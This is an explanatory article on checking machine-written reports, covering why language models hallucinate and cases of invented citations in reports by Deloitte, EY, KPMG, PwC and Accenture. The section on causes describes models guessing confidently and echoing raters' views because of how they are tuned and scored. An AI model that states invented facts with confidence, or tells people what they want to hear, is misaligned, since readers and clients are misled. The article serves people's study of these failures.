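# Human fact-checking of AI-generated reports in organisations

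## What checking a machine-written report involves

Human fact-checking of AI-generated reports means comparing a text drafted by a language model with its sources before anyone relies on the text or publishes it. A language model is a program that writes text in response to an instruction; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar products of this kind. Companies, law firms and public bodies use these programs to write up meetings, summarise long documents, compile morning news digests and write whole research reports with references. Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues at the accounting and consulting firm EY list audit reports, tax guidance and due diligence assessments among the documents in which even a minor factual error may have financial or regulatory consequences (*Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*).

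The reviewer (the person who checks a machine-written draft before use) has more direct access to the evidence for some of these documents than for others. Minutes are based on a recording, and a summary is based on a document that somebody already has, but for a research report the software finds the material itself. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how "deep research" products from OpenAI, Google and others work in loops, in which the system draws up a plan, sends queries to a search engine, summarises the results and then plans again. The report is the last of these summaries, and the person who ordered it may have read none of the pages it is based on.

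### Why a fluent sentence can be false

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. They then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate as helpful. Neither stage teaches it to look up facts, so, as Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) explain in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, the same mechanism produces both accurate and invented content in the same confident tone. The invented content is usually called hallucination, which is content that an AI system presents as fact although it is false or has no basis in any source.

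In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucination to both stages of training. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn from examples, so it cannot work out a date that is missing from its training text.

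Their proof compares two jobs: producing a valid statement, and sorting statements into valid and invalid from a mixture with half of each. The error rates of the two are linked:

err ≥ 2 · err(sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, which is small after the first stage of training. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the middle term hardly matters, and a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must also produce false ones. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is an estimate of how many are missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage.

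Tuning removes some of these errors. Kalai and colleagues say the rest persist largely because of how the field scores its tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" always earns zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice exam. Developers who tune a model to rank higher on these tests are therefore, in effect, training it to guess.

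It is unclear whether better scoring could end the problem. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program which always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, so their bound on errors does not hold for every program. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites a stricter result by Xu and colleagues, who prove that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. That definition presumably counts "I don't know" as a failure too, so the result matters less to someone who would accept an acknowledged gap in a report. The same overview names tuning as a further cause, because human raters prefer answers that agree with them and tuning on their ratings passes this preference on to the model.

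Missing knowledge also explains fewer errors than the birthday example suggests. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could reproduce 95 to 98% of the facts when given the passage leading up to them. They failed on 25 to 33% when asked about the facts in other ways with intermediate reasoning switched off. Switching reasoning on recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly. So newer systems that reason before they answer should do better on well-documented facts. The same improvement can't be expected for the details of a client's contract or last Tuesday's meeting, which were probably never in the training text.

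Tuning may help explain why AI-generated reports sound confident even when they are wrong. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) measured the probabilities inside open models as they begin an answer. In 16 to 47% of the tuned models' wrong answers, the model had given the right answer a probability of at least 0.2. For one question, the correct answer, St Basil's Cathedral, held about half the total probability, but this was split among several beginnings such as "Saint" and "St". The most likely single token, at 0.31, was "Mos", which began a different answer. In large tuned models this splitting mostly disappears, and the wrong token is simply more likely than the correct answer. Its average probability in such cases was 0.31 in the smallest tuned Qwen model and 0.57 in the largest, while in the untuned versions it stayed near 0.30 at every size. These models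 are smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the percentages may not carry over. Still, tuning seems to make wrong answers more definite as well as right ones, so a reviewer should not treat an assured sentence as a sign of accuracy.

A search engine helps because the program can fetch a reference instead of composing one, but it can still misread what it fetches. Sharpton and colleagues conclude that such tools shift the work of verification but don't eliminate it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that even with real search results, models made up 3 to 13% of the web addresses they gave.

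### Kinds of error

A claim, for the purposes of checking, is one statement in a report that a person can test on its own as true or false. Suppose that a hospital wrote to its 1,870 nurses in March 2024 and that 412 of them answered, of whom 31% said that they might leave within a year. A machine-written report on staffing could then go wrong in any of these ways (hospital and survey are imaginary):

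| Kind of error | Example | How a reviewer finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "The hospital has since opened a £2 million retention fund." There is no fund. | Searching for any source |
| Fabricated citation | A footnote credits two real professors with an article that they never wrote. | Searching for the article |
| Real source that does not say what is claimed | "Pay is the main reason for leaving", with a footnote to the survey, which asked for no reasons. | Reading the survey |
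| Wrong figure or date | "41% might leave within a year." | Reading the survey; sometimes the text, if another page has 31% |
| Lost qualification | "31% of nurses will leave within a year." | Reading the survey |
| Omission | The report is silent on how few nurses answered. | Reading the whole survey |

Few errors in a machine-written report show in the text itself. A careful reader can notice that a figure changes between page 2 and page 9, that a column does not add up, or that a precise statistic has no source. Someone who knows the field will notice more. Sharpton and colleagues advise suspicion when a specialist does not recognise a reference in their own subject, or when a result fits expectations perfectly. Such suspicion is a reason to open the source, but it does not establish whether the report is wrong. Even an attentive reader cannot see an omission by reading the report alone.

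The sentence about pay might well be true, but it is unsupported, because a supported claim is one that the cited source fully backs, and this source does not address pay. Some writers call such claims ungrounded. A checker can fix a true but unsupported claim by citing another source, but has to remove an invented one. Shoeibi and colleagues also list a case that the hospital example cannot show, in which a report accurately quotes a real source but gives wrong advice because a newer version of the rule has replaced the one quoted.

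### The steps of a full check

Checking starts with splitting the text into claims. The sentence "In 2024, 31% of the hospital's nurses, most of them on night shifts, said they might leave over pay" contains at least five: the year, the share, the group, the shifts and the reason. A reviewer who approves the sentence after confirming only the 31% has checked one of them. Zhan and colleagues use software to split reports this way and keep each claim linked to its citation. To test the method, two people also went through the complete records of 20 research runs by hand, including plans and intermediate findings. The records contained about 8,800 separate units, or about 440 per run.

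The reviewer then traces each claim to its source. For meeting minutes, the source is a point in the recording, and for a summary, it is a page of the original. A research report should give the source in a footnote; if it doesn't, the reviewer has to find a source or mark the claim as unsupported. Asking the program that wrote the report for help is unreliable. Sharpton and colleagues warn against having a model verify its own citations, since it will confidently confirm the fabricated ones.

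A reviewer needs to check that each cited source exists. A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist or combines details from several real works. Deloitte's 2025 report for the Australian government contained such citations. They are hard to spot by form because each part looks right on its own. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes well-known conferences paired with titles that no index contains, surnames from the right field recombined into new teams of authors, and titles that nearly paraphrase a real paper's. Of 100 fabricated citations that Ansari collected from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, 66 were wholly invented and 27 had only some details corrupted. A hurried reviewer is more likely to miss the partly corrupted ones, because a quick search brings up something that looks close enough.

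But a failed search does not prove that a reference was fabricated. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a citation as hallucinated if no authoritative record matches all its essential details (title, authors, address or identifier, venue, year), and it treats minor formatting errors separately. Telling hallucinations from errors takes some work. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined the computing-education literature of the ACM, a professional society for computing, and found that most suspicious references were mismatched catalogue data, valid variants or ordinary irregularities. Thirty references, in 14 papers, were hallucinated. A reviewer who finds no match should search again by hand, using the author's name or part of the title, before removing the reference.

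Many checks stop too early, as soon as the cited work turns up in a catalogue. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), citing a work means claiming both that it exists and that it says what the author claims it says. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a checking framework, CiteTracer, that tests these two claims separately. To test the second, somebody has to open the document and read the passage, with enough of the surrounding text to see what it is about.

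A reviewer who finds a report's figure in the source also needs to read the row, column heading and year to check that it refers to the same thing. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined figures in papers that AI research agents had written about their own experiments. Of 53 unsupported figures, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure, run or statistic. (Adjusted for how the study drew its sample, the share was 81%.) This is one benchmark, with the agents' own data as the source, and the mix of errors may differ in a consulting report. It does suggest that a reviewer who searches a PDF for "31%" and stops at the first match will miss a common kind of mistake.

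The reviewer then compares the claim with the passage, checking, for example, whether "nurses who answered" has become "nurses" or "may" has become "will". *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) lists selective citation, misrepresentation and amplification among the known distortions, all of which predate language models. If the cited document does not support the claim, Zhan and colleagues search everything else the system retrieved. They classify the claim as wrongly cited if another document supports it and as fabricated if none does. These comparisons require judgement, and people are not always consistent. In *Beyond fabrication*, two annotators agreed on 94% of 48 claims, but when one of them relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the first labels, only 75% of the labels matched. Every change was towards "wrong source", possibly because misplaced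 figures are easy to miss on a first pass.

The last step is to go through the sources for anything important that the report left out. This is slow because nothing in the draft shows where something is missing. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports on a Yale study in which AI-drafted clinical notes often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. Such a note can mislead a doctor even if every sentence in it is correct. With research reports, the reviewer should also reread the original request, since Zhan and colleagues found that systems sometimes silently ignored a condition in it, such as "full-time" in a search for jobs. They also found that later steps in a system's research sometimes build on an earlier false finding, so a reviewer who finds a false claim should recheck the conclusions that depend on it, even if those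 conclusions have accurate citations.

### Proofreading and sign-off

Proofreading differs from fact-checking because a proofreader compares the text with the rules of the language and the house style, and rarely has to consult sources. Language models seldom make the mistakes that proofreaders look for, so a proofreader can find nothing to correct in a draft that contains every error in the table.

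When managers sign off a report, they decide to let it go out under the organisation's name. They ask whether the conclusions make sense and whether the client will accept them, and generally assume that somebody else has opened the sources. If nobody has, the sign-off establishes who is responsible for errors but does not find them. Even senior managers cannot rely on their experience instead of reading the sources, because, as Sharpton and colleagues note, readers cannot tell whether a confident claim is correct when it is outside their own field.

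### Terms for what reviewers do

If a draft contains ten errors and the reviewer finds seven, the detection rate is 70%. The other three are escaped errors, which pass review and reach the reader or client. An organisation rarely knows its detection rate, because it would have to know how many errors the drafts contained.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking independently, and so to miss problems the machine doesn't flag. For example, if a citation checker marks three of sixty footnotes in red, a reviewer showing this bias opens those three and approves the other fifty-seven unread. If one of the fifty-seven is false, the reviewer has also shown overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting an output that is right, which wastes time and sometimes introduces a mistake into a correct text. These terms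 also apply to AI answers, which are texts that a language model writes in reply to a query where a search engine would return a ranked list of results. The person who asked is often the only reviewer of an AI answer.

Calibrated trust lies between the two, rising and falling with how reliable the output is. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, take the idea from Lee and See, who developed it for automation in general. If a tool gets nearly all meeting dates right but one legal quotation in five wrong, a reviewer with calibrated trust checks a sample of the dates and compares every quotation with the judgment it comes from. The reviewer can know those two rates only if someone has compared a fair number of the tool's drafts with their sources and counted the errors.

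## Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) checked the footnotes of a report it had already published and marked about a third of them "Review required". The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte had written the report and used ChatGPT for part of the work. The department has since released much of the correspondence under freedom of information law (DEWR, 2025), so outsiders can see who checked the report, when, and what they missed.

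### Three versions of one report

The department runs the Targeted Compliance Framework. Since July 2018, this largely automated system has suspended or cut welfare payments when recipients have not met the conditions attached to them. In December 2024 the department commissioned Deloitte to examine whether the system, including its computer code, followed the law and government policy. Deloitte delivered a Statement of Assurance dated 18 June 2025 and a final report dated 4 July.

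The department checked the final draft. On 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems: nine broken web links and three page-number errors. Someone had evidently clicked on the links, but the books and articles that later caused the trouble had none, so this check could not expose them. The timetable then gave the department one more day to comment and Deloitte one day to fix the layout and remove the word "draft".

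On 22 August a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* sent questions about two books and two articles in the footnotes. The questions came from Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney. The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte's government-funded report written with AI* also quotes him. The department asked Deloitte to answer by the end of the day. That afternoon Deloitte drafted a press statement saying that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". It asked the department to approve the statement, but the deputy secretary declined. In a letter the same evening, Deloitte confirmed that the errors were limited to the footnotes and the reference list and did not affect the report's substance.

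On 27 August, five days after that assurance, the journalist asked about a quotation that was attributed to a court case but did not appear in the court's orders. The department then demanded a full check of every reference.

Deloitte's first written acknowledgement of AI's role was a letter of 2 September to another department, which was considering whether the affair counted as a "significant event" under a government purchasing agreement. In the letter, released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said it had told its client about the nature and cause of the errors. The client disputed this in a letter dated 8 September, part of a second release by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). Deputy secretary Tania Rishniw wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologised for "poorly transcribed citations and references" but had never attributed them to generative AI.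 She asked Deloitte to correct its statement and to immediately repay the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11.

Deloitte sent corrected versions of both documents on 26 September. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the new report on Friday 3 October, which Region notes was the start of a long weekend in much of the country. The department's web page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), understated the changes by describing them as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". According to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), Deloitte had deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and rewritten the reference list. In its covering letter, Deloitte also mentioned a revised summary of the court case and edits to the body of the text.

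In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), dated 14 October, chief executive Joanne Gorton accepted that the report had fallen short of the firm's own quality standards. Deloitte also agreed to repay the final instalment, according to TechRadar's *Deloitte forced to refund Aussie government after admitting it used AI*. The instalment is about 22% of the fee, which TechRadar gives as A$440,000 and Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) as A$439,000. Deloitte therefore kept more than three quarters of the fee, although a headline such as *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report* could suggest that it repaid the whole sum. It may have faced a larger commercial risk by December, when, according to Bloomberg Law, the Department of Finance was reviewing whether Deloitte should stay on the list of approved government suppliers.

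A third version followed on 3 February 2026. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations says only that it addresses "identified corrections". As of September 2026 it had given no details on the page, and no published source seems to explain what the corrections were. Anyone who relied on the September 2025 version would have to find the old file and compare the two to learn whether the passage they used has changed.

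### What Deloitte used AI for

The department had agreed to one use of AI, a set of tools built around ChatGPT to help analyse the compliance system's code. Deloitte had proposed the tools and set out the risks. The department assessed the proposal before agreeing, and had the tools run under its own licence in its own cloud account.

Deloitte used AI for two more tasks after the review ended and before it issued the documents, and did not tell the client about either. According to Rishniw's letter, Deloitte acknowledged that this broke its own policy. In its letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte described both as publishing tasks. In one, staff asked the software to further shorten a prepared summary of a court case. In the other, they gave it a list of sources and the draft citations and asked it to "complete and format" them according to a style guide.

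Much of what went wrong probably came from using a language model to complete references as well as format them. Putting a title in italics doesn't change the information in a reference, but a missing title has to be looked up, and a language model may guess it instead. Staff who thought of the whole job as formatting may have checked it only lightly, as people usually do with formatting.

This explanation is incomplete, because Deloitte says that the software also received the full source list. Either the list lacked the works in question or the model did not use what was on it. It is unclear from the letter which happened. If the works were missing from the list, Deloitte's researchers may never have had a source at all.

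Deloitte names two tools, ChatGPT and its in-house platform MyAssist, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Both models are old by 2026 standards, so the case is poor evidence of how often current systems would make the same mistakes. It is better evidence of how people check AI output.

Deloitte has given two accounts of its review of the AI output. On 2 September it wrote that staff had reviewed the output in accordance with their training and the firm's policies, and that the review had corrected some errors but not all. In October Gorton wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both can be true if somebody looked over the output without doing everything the policies required. But the accounts point to different remedies. A firm needs a better procedure if its reviewers followed the existing one and still missed invented books, and it needs to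 enforce the existing one if they skipped it.

The corrected report does not clear this up. In its covering letter, Deloitte says that the methodology sections now record the agreed use of AI on the code. It mentions no such addition about the citations or the court case, to which it had traced the errors.

### Which checks would have caught the errors

The July report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, citing *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* in six footnotes and *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion* in a seventh. The journalist reported that Crawford had confirmed that neither book existed. All seven footnotes gave page numbers, which suggests that somebody had consulted the books. Checking the publisher's catalogue to see whether the books existed would have caught all seven. The same kind of check would have exposed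 an article credited to Carolyn Adams. The footnote named a real law journal and gave a volume, an issue and a first page, and the contents list of that issue would have shown something else at that page.

The miscitation of Terry Carney's article is harder to catch because the article is real. The footnotes had the right author, journal, year and issue but a false title. A quick search would have found the real article, and a hurried reviewer might have corrected the title and missed the more serious complaint. Deloitte cited Carney to support building the system from separate modules, but the journalist pointed out that he argues against "excessive restricted conditionality", meaning tying welfare payments too rigidly to conditions. A reviewer can catch this kind of error only by opening the source and comparing the passage with the claim.

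Deloitte called the objection "largely academic in nature" and "misguided". It replied that Carney says too much conditionality makes a system inflexible, and that Deloitte itself was arguing that modules would make the system flexible enough to treat cases individually. This may be sensible advice about software, but by Deloitte's own account Carney's article describes the problem and not Deloitte's remedy, so it does not support the recommendation even with the title corrected.

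The summary of the court case contained several errors. Deanna Amato had sued the Commonwealth over a debt raised by an earlier automated welfare scheme, widely known as robodebt, and in November 2019 the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed to. Deloitte's report quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of a decision by "Justice Davis". The judge's name is Davies, the orders have no paragraph 25 or 26, and the quotation appears nowhere in them. A second quotation was genuine, but the report cited it to paragraph 30 when it came from paragraph 9. In three places, the report also gave the case the reference number of an unrelated migration case from 2021.

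Any reviewer who opened the orders to check the quotation would have found these errors. If Deloitte's account of the task is right, a reviewer might have caught the quotation even more quickly by comparing the software's output with its input. The software was supposed to shorten a summary that staff had already prepared, so any quotation missing from that summary had to be new. Entering the reference number in a legal database would have brought up the wrong case. TechRadar's report mistakenly attributes the quotation to a person who does not exist, when Deloitte had misspelt the name of a real judge.

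The department's own check covered much more than the journalist's questions. It marked 46 of the final report's 140 entries for review, and 13 of 45 in the Statement of Assurance. Not all of the marked entries were invented references. Some were marked because of a publication date, or because a web page had since changed. One entry swaps the first names of two authors. Another cites nonexistent sections of the Social Security (Administration) Act, although the report was reviewing whether a system follows that Act. The department could not find the cited item for about 20 of the 46 entries. One of these items was a 2018 overview of the framework credited to the department's own predecessor, so the department was better placed than anyone else to know whether it existed.

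The table also shows that careful checking can be inconsistent. The July report cited an Ombudsman's report as "No 3 of 2017" in five footnotes, when it was No 2. The department's checker marked the mistake in three of them and passed it in the other two. The checker also passed a Carney article that Deloitte's two documents cited to different journals. One web address ended in "dewr.gov.au+2", repeated several times, and the checker still counted the entry as accurate. These slips are small, but the checker made them while reading only the references, looking for bad ones, and knowing there were many.

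The table has columns for titles, authors, dates and links. Nothing in them shows that anyone compared a cited passage with the sentence it was cited to support. "Accurate" therefore means that the department found the work and that its details seemed right. Most of the footnotes marked this way could still have the same fault as the Carney one.

### Whether the findings stand

When Deloitte sent the corrected versions, it wrote that the updates did not change the findings and recommendations. The government said much the same in October. Rishniw had been more critical in her letter a few weeks earlier, writing that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis and recommendations".

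The findings in Deloitte's report vary widely in how much of their evidence is lost when a footnote is removed. This matters because a claim can be true even without support, so a missing footnote doesn't by itself settle whether a finding is right.

The errors in the original report barely weaken its central finding. In the corrected version, *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), Deloitte concludes that it cannot give assurance that the system works as the law requires, because nobody can trace the system's rules back to the legislation. Deloitte had received documents listing more than 370 business rules, many without a consistent link to law or policy. It found no record of human decisions where the law requires an official to decide. The department had already found three defects that harmed at least 1,326 people, two of which had gone unnoticed for over five years. This evidence comes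 from the department's files, interviews and code, and does not depend on any book by Crawford. The department accepted the conclusion, although it had every reason to dispute it.

Austaxpolicy's *Final Report Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* notes that the Commonwealth Ombudsman separately found that agencies had cancelled payments under the framework unlawfully. This makes Deloitte's overall conclusion less surprising, but it doesn't confirm Deloitte's analysis of the code, because the Ombudsman was answering a narrower question.

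Other parts of the report depend much more on the literature. Deloitte says it carried out an extensive literature review and compared compliance systems in other countries to establish what good practice looks like. The cited works are the evidence for any recommendation based on this research, so a reader who cannot find them has to trust Deloitte's account.

The replacements that Deloitte offered on 22 August give a reason to be suspicious of this part:

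| Reference in the July report | What Deloitte put in its place | What the two share |
|---|---|---|
| Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* (2021), with page numbers in six footnotes | A chapter by Bennett Moses, Boughey and Crawford in *The Automated State* (2021), without page numbers | One author, publisher, year |
| Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion* (2021) | *Interpreting Executive Power* (2020), a whole book edited by Boughey and Crawford | One name, publisher |
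| Adams, "Choice, Responsibility and the Regulation of Behaviour" (2012) | Adams, "One office, three champions?" (2014), on the office of the Information Commissioner, and an article by Baldwin and Black (2008) | Author of one of the two |
| Carney, "Automating Compliance and Administrative Justice in Australia's Welfare State" (2024) | Carney, "Automation and conditionality" (2024) | Author, journal, issue |

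The change to the Carney entry looks like a repair, because it restores the title of a real reference. The change to the Adams entry looks more like a substitution, because the new article has a different subject, year and journal and needs a second article beside it. The department's checker thought the footnote for the second Crawford book referred to *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution* (2017), but Deloitte named a different book. If a researcher had taken the point from a particular page, Deloitte should have been able to identify that page.

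Rudge made a similar complaint about the September version in *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*, objecting that Deloitte had not simply swapped each hallucinated reference for a real one. If the original source can't be recovered, the writers may have written the sentence first and looked for support afterwards. This is only a suspicion, because poor record-keeping could leave the same gap. But one footnote in the corrected report cites a government web page dated 2 September 2025, although, according to its limitations section, the report reflects work completed by 4 July. The page may have existed earlier in another form, and the point it supports, a standard model of risk management, is uncontroversial. The footnote still shows that somebody revised the evidence after the analysis was over.

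The first version of Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025) has a related problem, because it cites the nonexistent Crawford book as an example of the literature the review covered. A point of law can still be proved another way if its footnote is wrong, but this footnote was the proof that Deloitte had done the reading, and Deloitte could not have read this book. In the September version, the same footnote begins with Carney instead.

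A more general argument against Deloitte is that readers cannot check its best evidence. The interview records and many of the department's documents are "held on file", so an outsider like Rudge could test only the public footnotes. Since so many of those failed, it is reasonable to trust the private evidence less. How much less depends on whether the same cause could have affected both. If, as Deloitte says, AI touched only the citations and one case summary at the very end, the invented books give little reason to doubt the interviews.

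The code analysis is harder to set aside because Deloitte used ChatGPT for it too. In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte said that staff reviewed the output of both the code tools and MyAssist but did not find every error. It did not say whether any of the missed errors concerned the code. The released correspondence does not show that anyone outside Deloitte repeated the code analysis.

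Deloitte's assurance that nothing of substance changed should carry little weight by itself. It rests on what the firm calls an "Independent Review", but Deloitte's own chief risk officer directed that review, so it was independent of the project team at most. The firm's first assurance, given within hours on 22 August, was wrong about where the errors were. The corrected report also still contains at least one small error. It names the Administrative Appeals Tribunal as a source of outside scrutiny, although the Administrative Review Tribunal had replaced that body in October 2024 and is named correctly two pages earlier.

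So the critics are right about the literature, but Deloitte's main finding is probably correct. This matters for people who have already used the report. In *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report*, the Australian Council of Social Service demanded an end to the framework because the review could not give assurance that the framework operates lawfully. That argument relies on the best-supported part of the report. Brookes, in *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier*, singled out the international comparison, which has weaker support. The department's checker found all the foreign studies cited near the end of the report except an article on Sweden, but apparently did not check their contents, so it would be worth reading them before repeating the comparison.

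## Invented sources at other consulting firms and law firms

Deloitte's report for the Australian government was one of several from large consulting firms with references that nobody could find. Deloitte's Canadian firm had to correct a report for a provincial government in 2025, and in 2026 outside auditors found false references in publications by EY, KPMG, PwC and Accenture. Some of these firms already had rules meant to prevent this. According to The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026), PwC told the Financial Times that it had quality control processes and expected all its people to follow them, but did not explain how the errors got through. Law firms have made the same mistakes in court filings, which the lawyer who signs them has a legal duty to check.

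### What the auditors found

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte about C$1.6 million for a health workforce plan. Raconteur, a British business magazine, reports that at least four of the plan's citations were to work that does not exist. Deloitte Canada said it stood by its recommendations and had used AI only to support a small number of citations, not to write the plan. Deloitte had given a similar response in Australia.

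Most of the other counts come from GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, a series of audits that began in May 2026. GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text and checks references. The first consulting report it audited in the series was EY Canada's *Points of Attack*, a 44-page report on theft from loyalty schemes such as air miles. EY Canada published it in late 2025 to promote its cybersecurity services. According to Raconteur, 16 of the report's 27 citations were to nonexistent sources and another four "may not exist online".

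A reviewer could have caught one of EY's mistakes without opening any source. In the summary, EY valued all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and wrote that 30 to 50% of them go unused. On page 10, it gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone, which would make the total at least $400 billion. EY's list of sources has a Forbes article for the $200 billion figure and a McKinsey report for the 30 to 50% figure, but GPTZero could not find either one.

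KPMG's October 2025 *Total Experience* describes how companies around the world use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to serve customers. GPTZero found that 5 of the 45 citations accurately identify a real source. Another 28 loosely match a real source, usually under a made-up title, and 12 are too vague to trace.

GPTZero also checked whether the 33 sources it could identify supported the claims KPMG cited them for. It judged that 12 fully supported the claim, 7 supported part of it and 14 did not support it. Only one of the five accurate citations led to a source that fully supported KPMG's claim, compared with 6 of the 16 that GPTZero classed as hallucinated. These numbers are small, but they suggest that most of the unsupported claims would have remained even if KPMG had corrected every title in the list.

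One of these claims is about AI agents at the telecoms company KPN, but the agents in the source are people. Another is about AI agents that predict disruptions on a Japanese railway, and KPMG seems to have based it on a 2019 press release that does not mention AI. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed what KPMG had written about them. KPMG could have learned of these objections by asking them before publication.

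PwC Middle East mostly cited real sources, but many of them did not support its claims. GPTZero examined four of its reports from 2024 to 2026 and classed only four citations as fabricated. One was a study of air quality in Riyadh that does not appear in the journal PwC named. In *Transforming Governance* (2025), PwC wrote that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using a PwC framework called Citizen Pulse, but none of the four sources it cited mentions the framework. PwC Australia seems to have run surveys under that name between 2018 and 2023, so the writer or the software may have confused the two.

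In another report, PwC wrote that China had 13 million public charging points for electric vehicles, citing the International Energy Agency. The agency's figure was 3.58 million. GPTZero found the 13 million figure elsewhere in the agency's data, where it was a number of electric cars sold. This is the kind of misplaced figure described in the first section.

The most recent audit concerns *Leapfrogging Development*, a report on AI in African farming that Accenture wrote with researchers at IE University in Madrid. GPTZero rejected 15 of the report's 89 sources as fabricated, according to *Pinsamt för hela konsultbranschen*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. Three of the rejected references lead only to organisations' home pages. A fourth cites the *East African Journal of Digital Development*, which has no entry in two large research databases. Across three documents by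 Accenture researchers, GPTZero rejected 31 of 245 sources, but two of those documents were not official company publications.

| Report | What the auditors counted | What the firm did |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Canada, health workforce plan | At least 4 citations to nonexistent work | Corrected the report |
| EY Canada, loyalty schemes | 16 of 27 sources nonexistent, 4 more doubtful | Withdrew the report |
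| KPMG, customer experience | 5 of 45 citations accurate | Withdrew the report |
| PwC Middle East, four reports | 4 fabricated citations, many unsupported claims | Began updating citations |
| Accenture, farming in Africa | 15 of 89 sources rejected | Promised a corrected edition |

These figures can't be used to rank the firms, because the auditors did not count the same thing each time. GPTZero found a likely real source for each of the 16 KPMG citations that it called hallucinated. The titles, and often the authors or dates, were wrong, but a reader could still find a page on the subject with some effort. EY cited a McKinsey report that was never written, so its readers had no source to find. PwC has the fewest fabricated citations in the table but may have made the most serious false claim, that four governments use a framework they do not appear to use.

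### How GPTZero checks a reference

GPTZero uses a program to find and scan public reports by large consulting firms. The program searches the open web and academic databases for each reference and flags any it cannot match (Fortune, 2026). A staff member then checks the flagged references by hand. Cawley (2026) reports in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* that a person checked each of the 31 sources rejected in the Accenture audit.

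The manual check matters because the software flags too many citations. GPTZero claims that it catches 99 of every 100 flawed citations, but concedes that its false alarm rate is higher because it flags any reference it can't verify online, which could easily include a printed government report from 1994. In the KPMG audit, the software marked most of the 45 citations in red, and a person then reviewed them and classed 16 as hallucinated.

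GPTZero counts a citation as hallucinated if its errors are typical of language models and rare in human writing, such as a title joined to another paper's authors or a first name guessed from an initial. Spelling mistakes and dead links do not count. GPTZero seems not to have followed this rule strictly in its audit of the EY report, where it labelled an article from the news site BleepingComputer as hallucinated because the link failed, while noting that the site might have removed the article. One or two of the 16 citations it labelled as hallucinated may therefore be real articles that have since disappeared, which would still leave at least 14.

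GPTZero found 19 hallucinations among the 141 citations in Deloitte's report for the Australian government. That is close to the 20 or so items that the department's own checker could not find. The comparison is only a rough test of GPTZero's work, because the two lists may not match exactly.

GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding false references. It uses the audits to advertise its citation checker, and its warning that people who rely only on human verification will be overwhelmed by false references is best read as marketing. The counts are more trustworthy, because GPTZero published the disputed citations for anyone to look up and the Financial Times verified its findings on both PwC and KPMG. Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI* notes the KPMG verification.

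A false reference doesn't prove that AI wrote the report, or even that AI produced the reference. People also introduce false references when they cite from memory or copy each other's bibliographies without checking them. GPTZero says that its Accenture audit does not prove AI authorship, according to Dagens PS. There is better evidence of AI use in one of the PwC reports, where a web address contains "utm_source=chatgpt.com", a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links. Somebody evidently found that page through ChatGPT, but may still have written the text without it.

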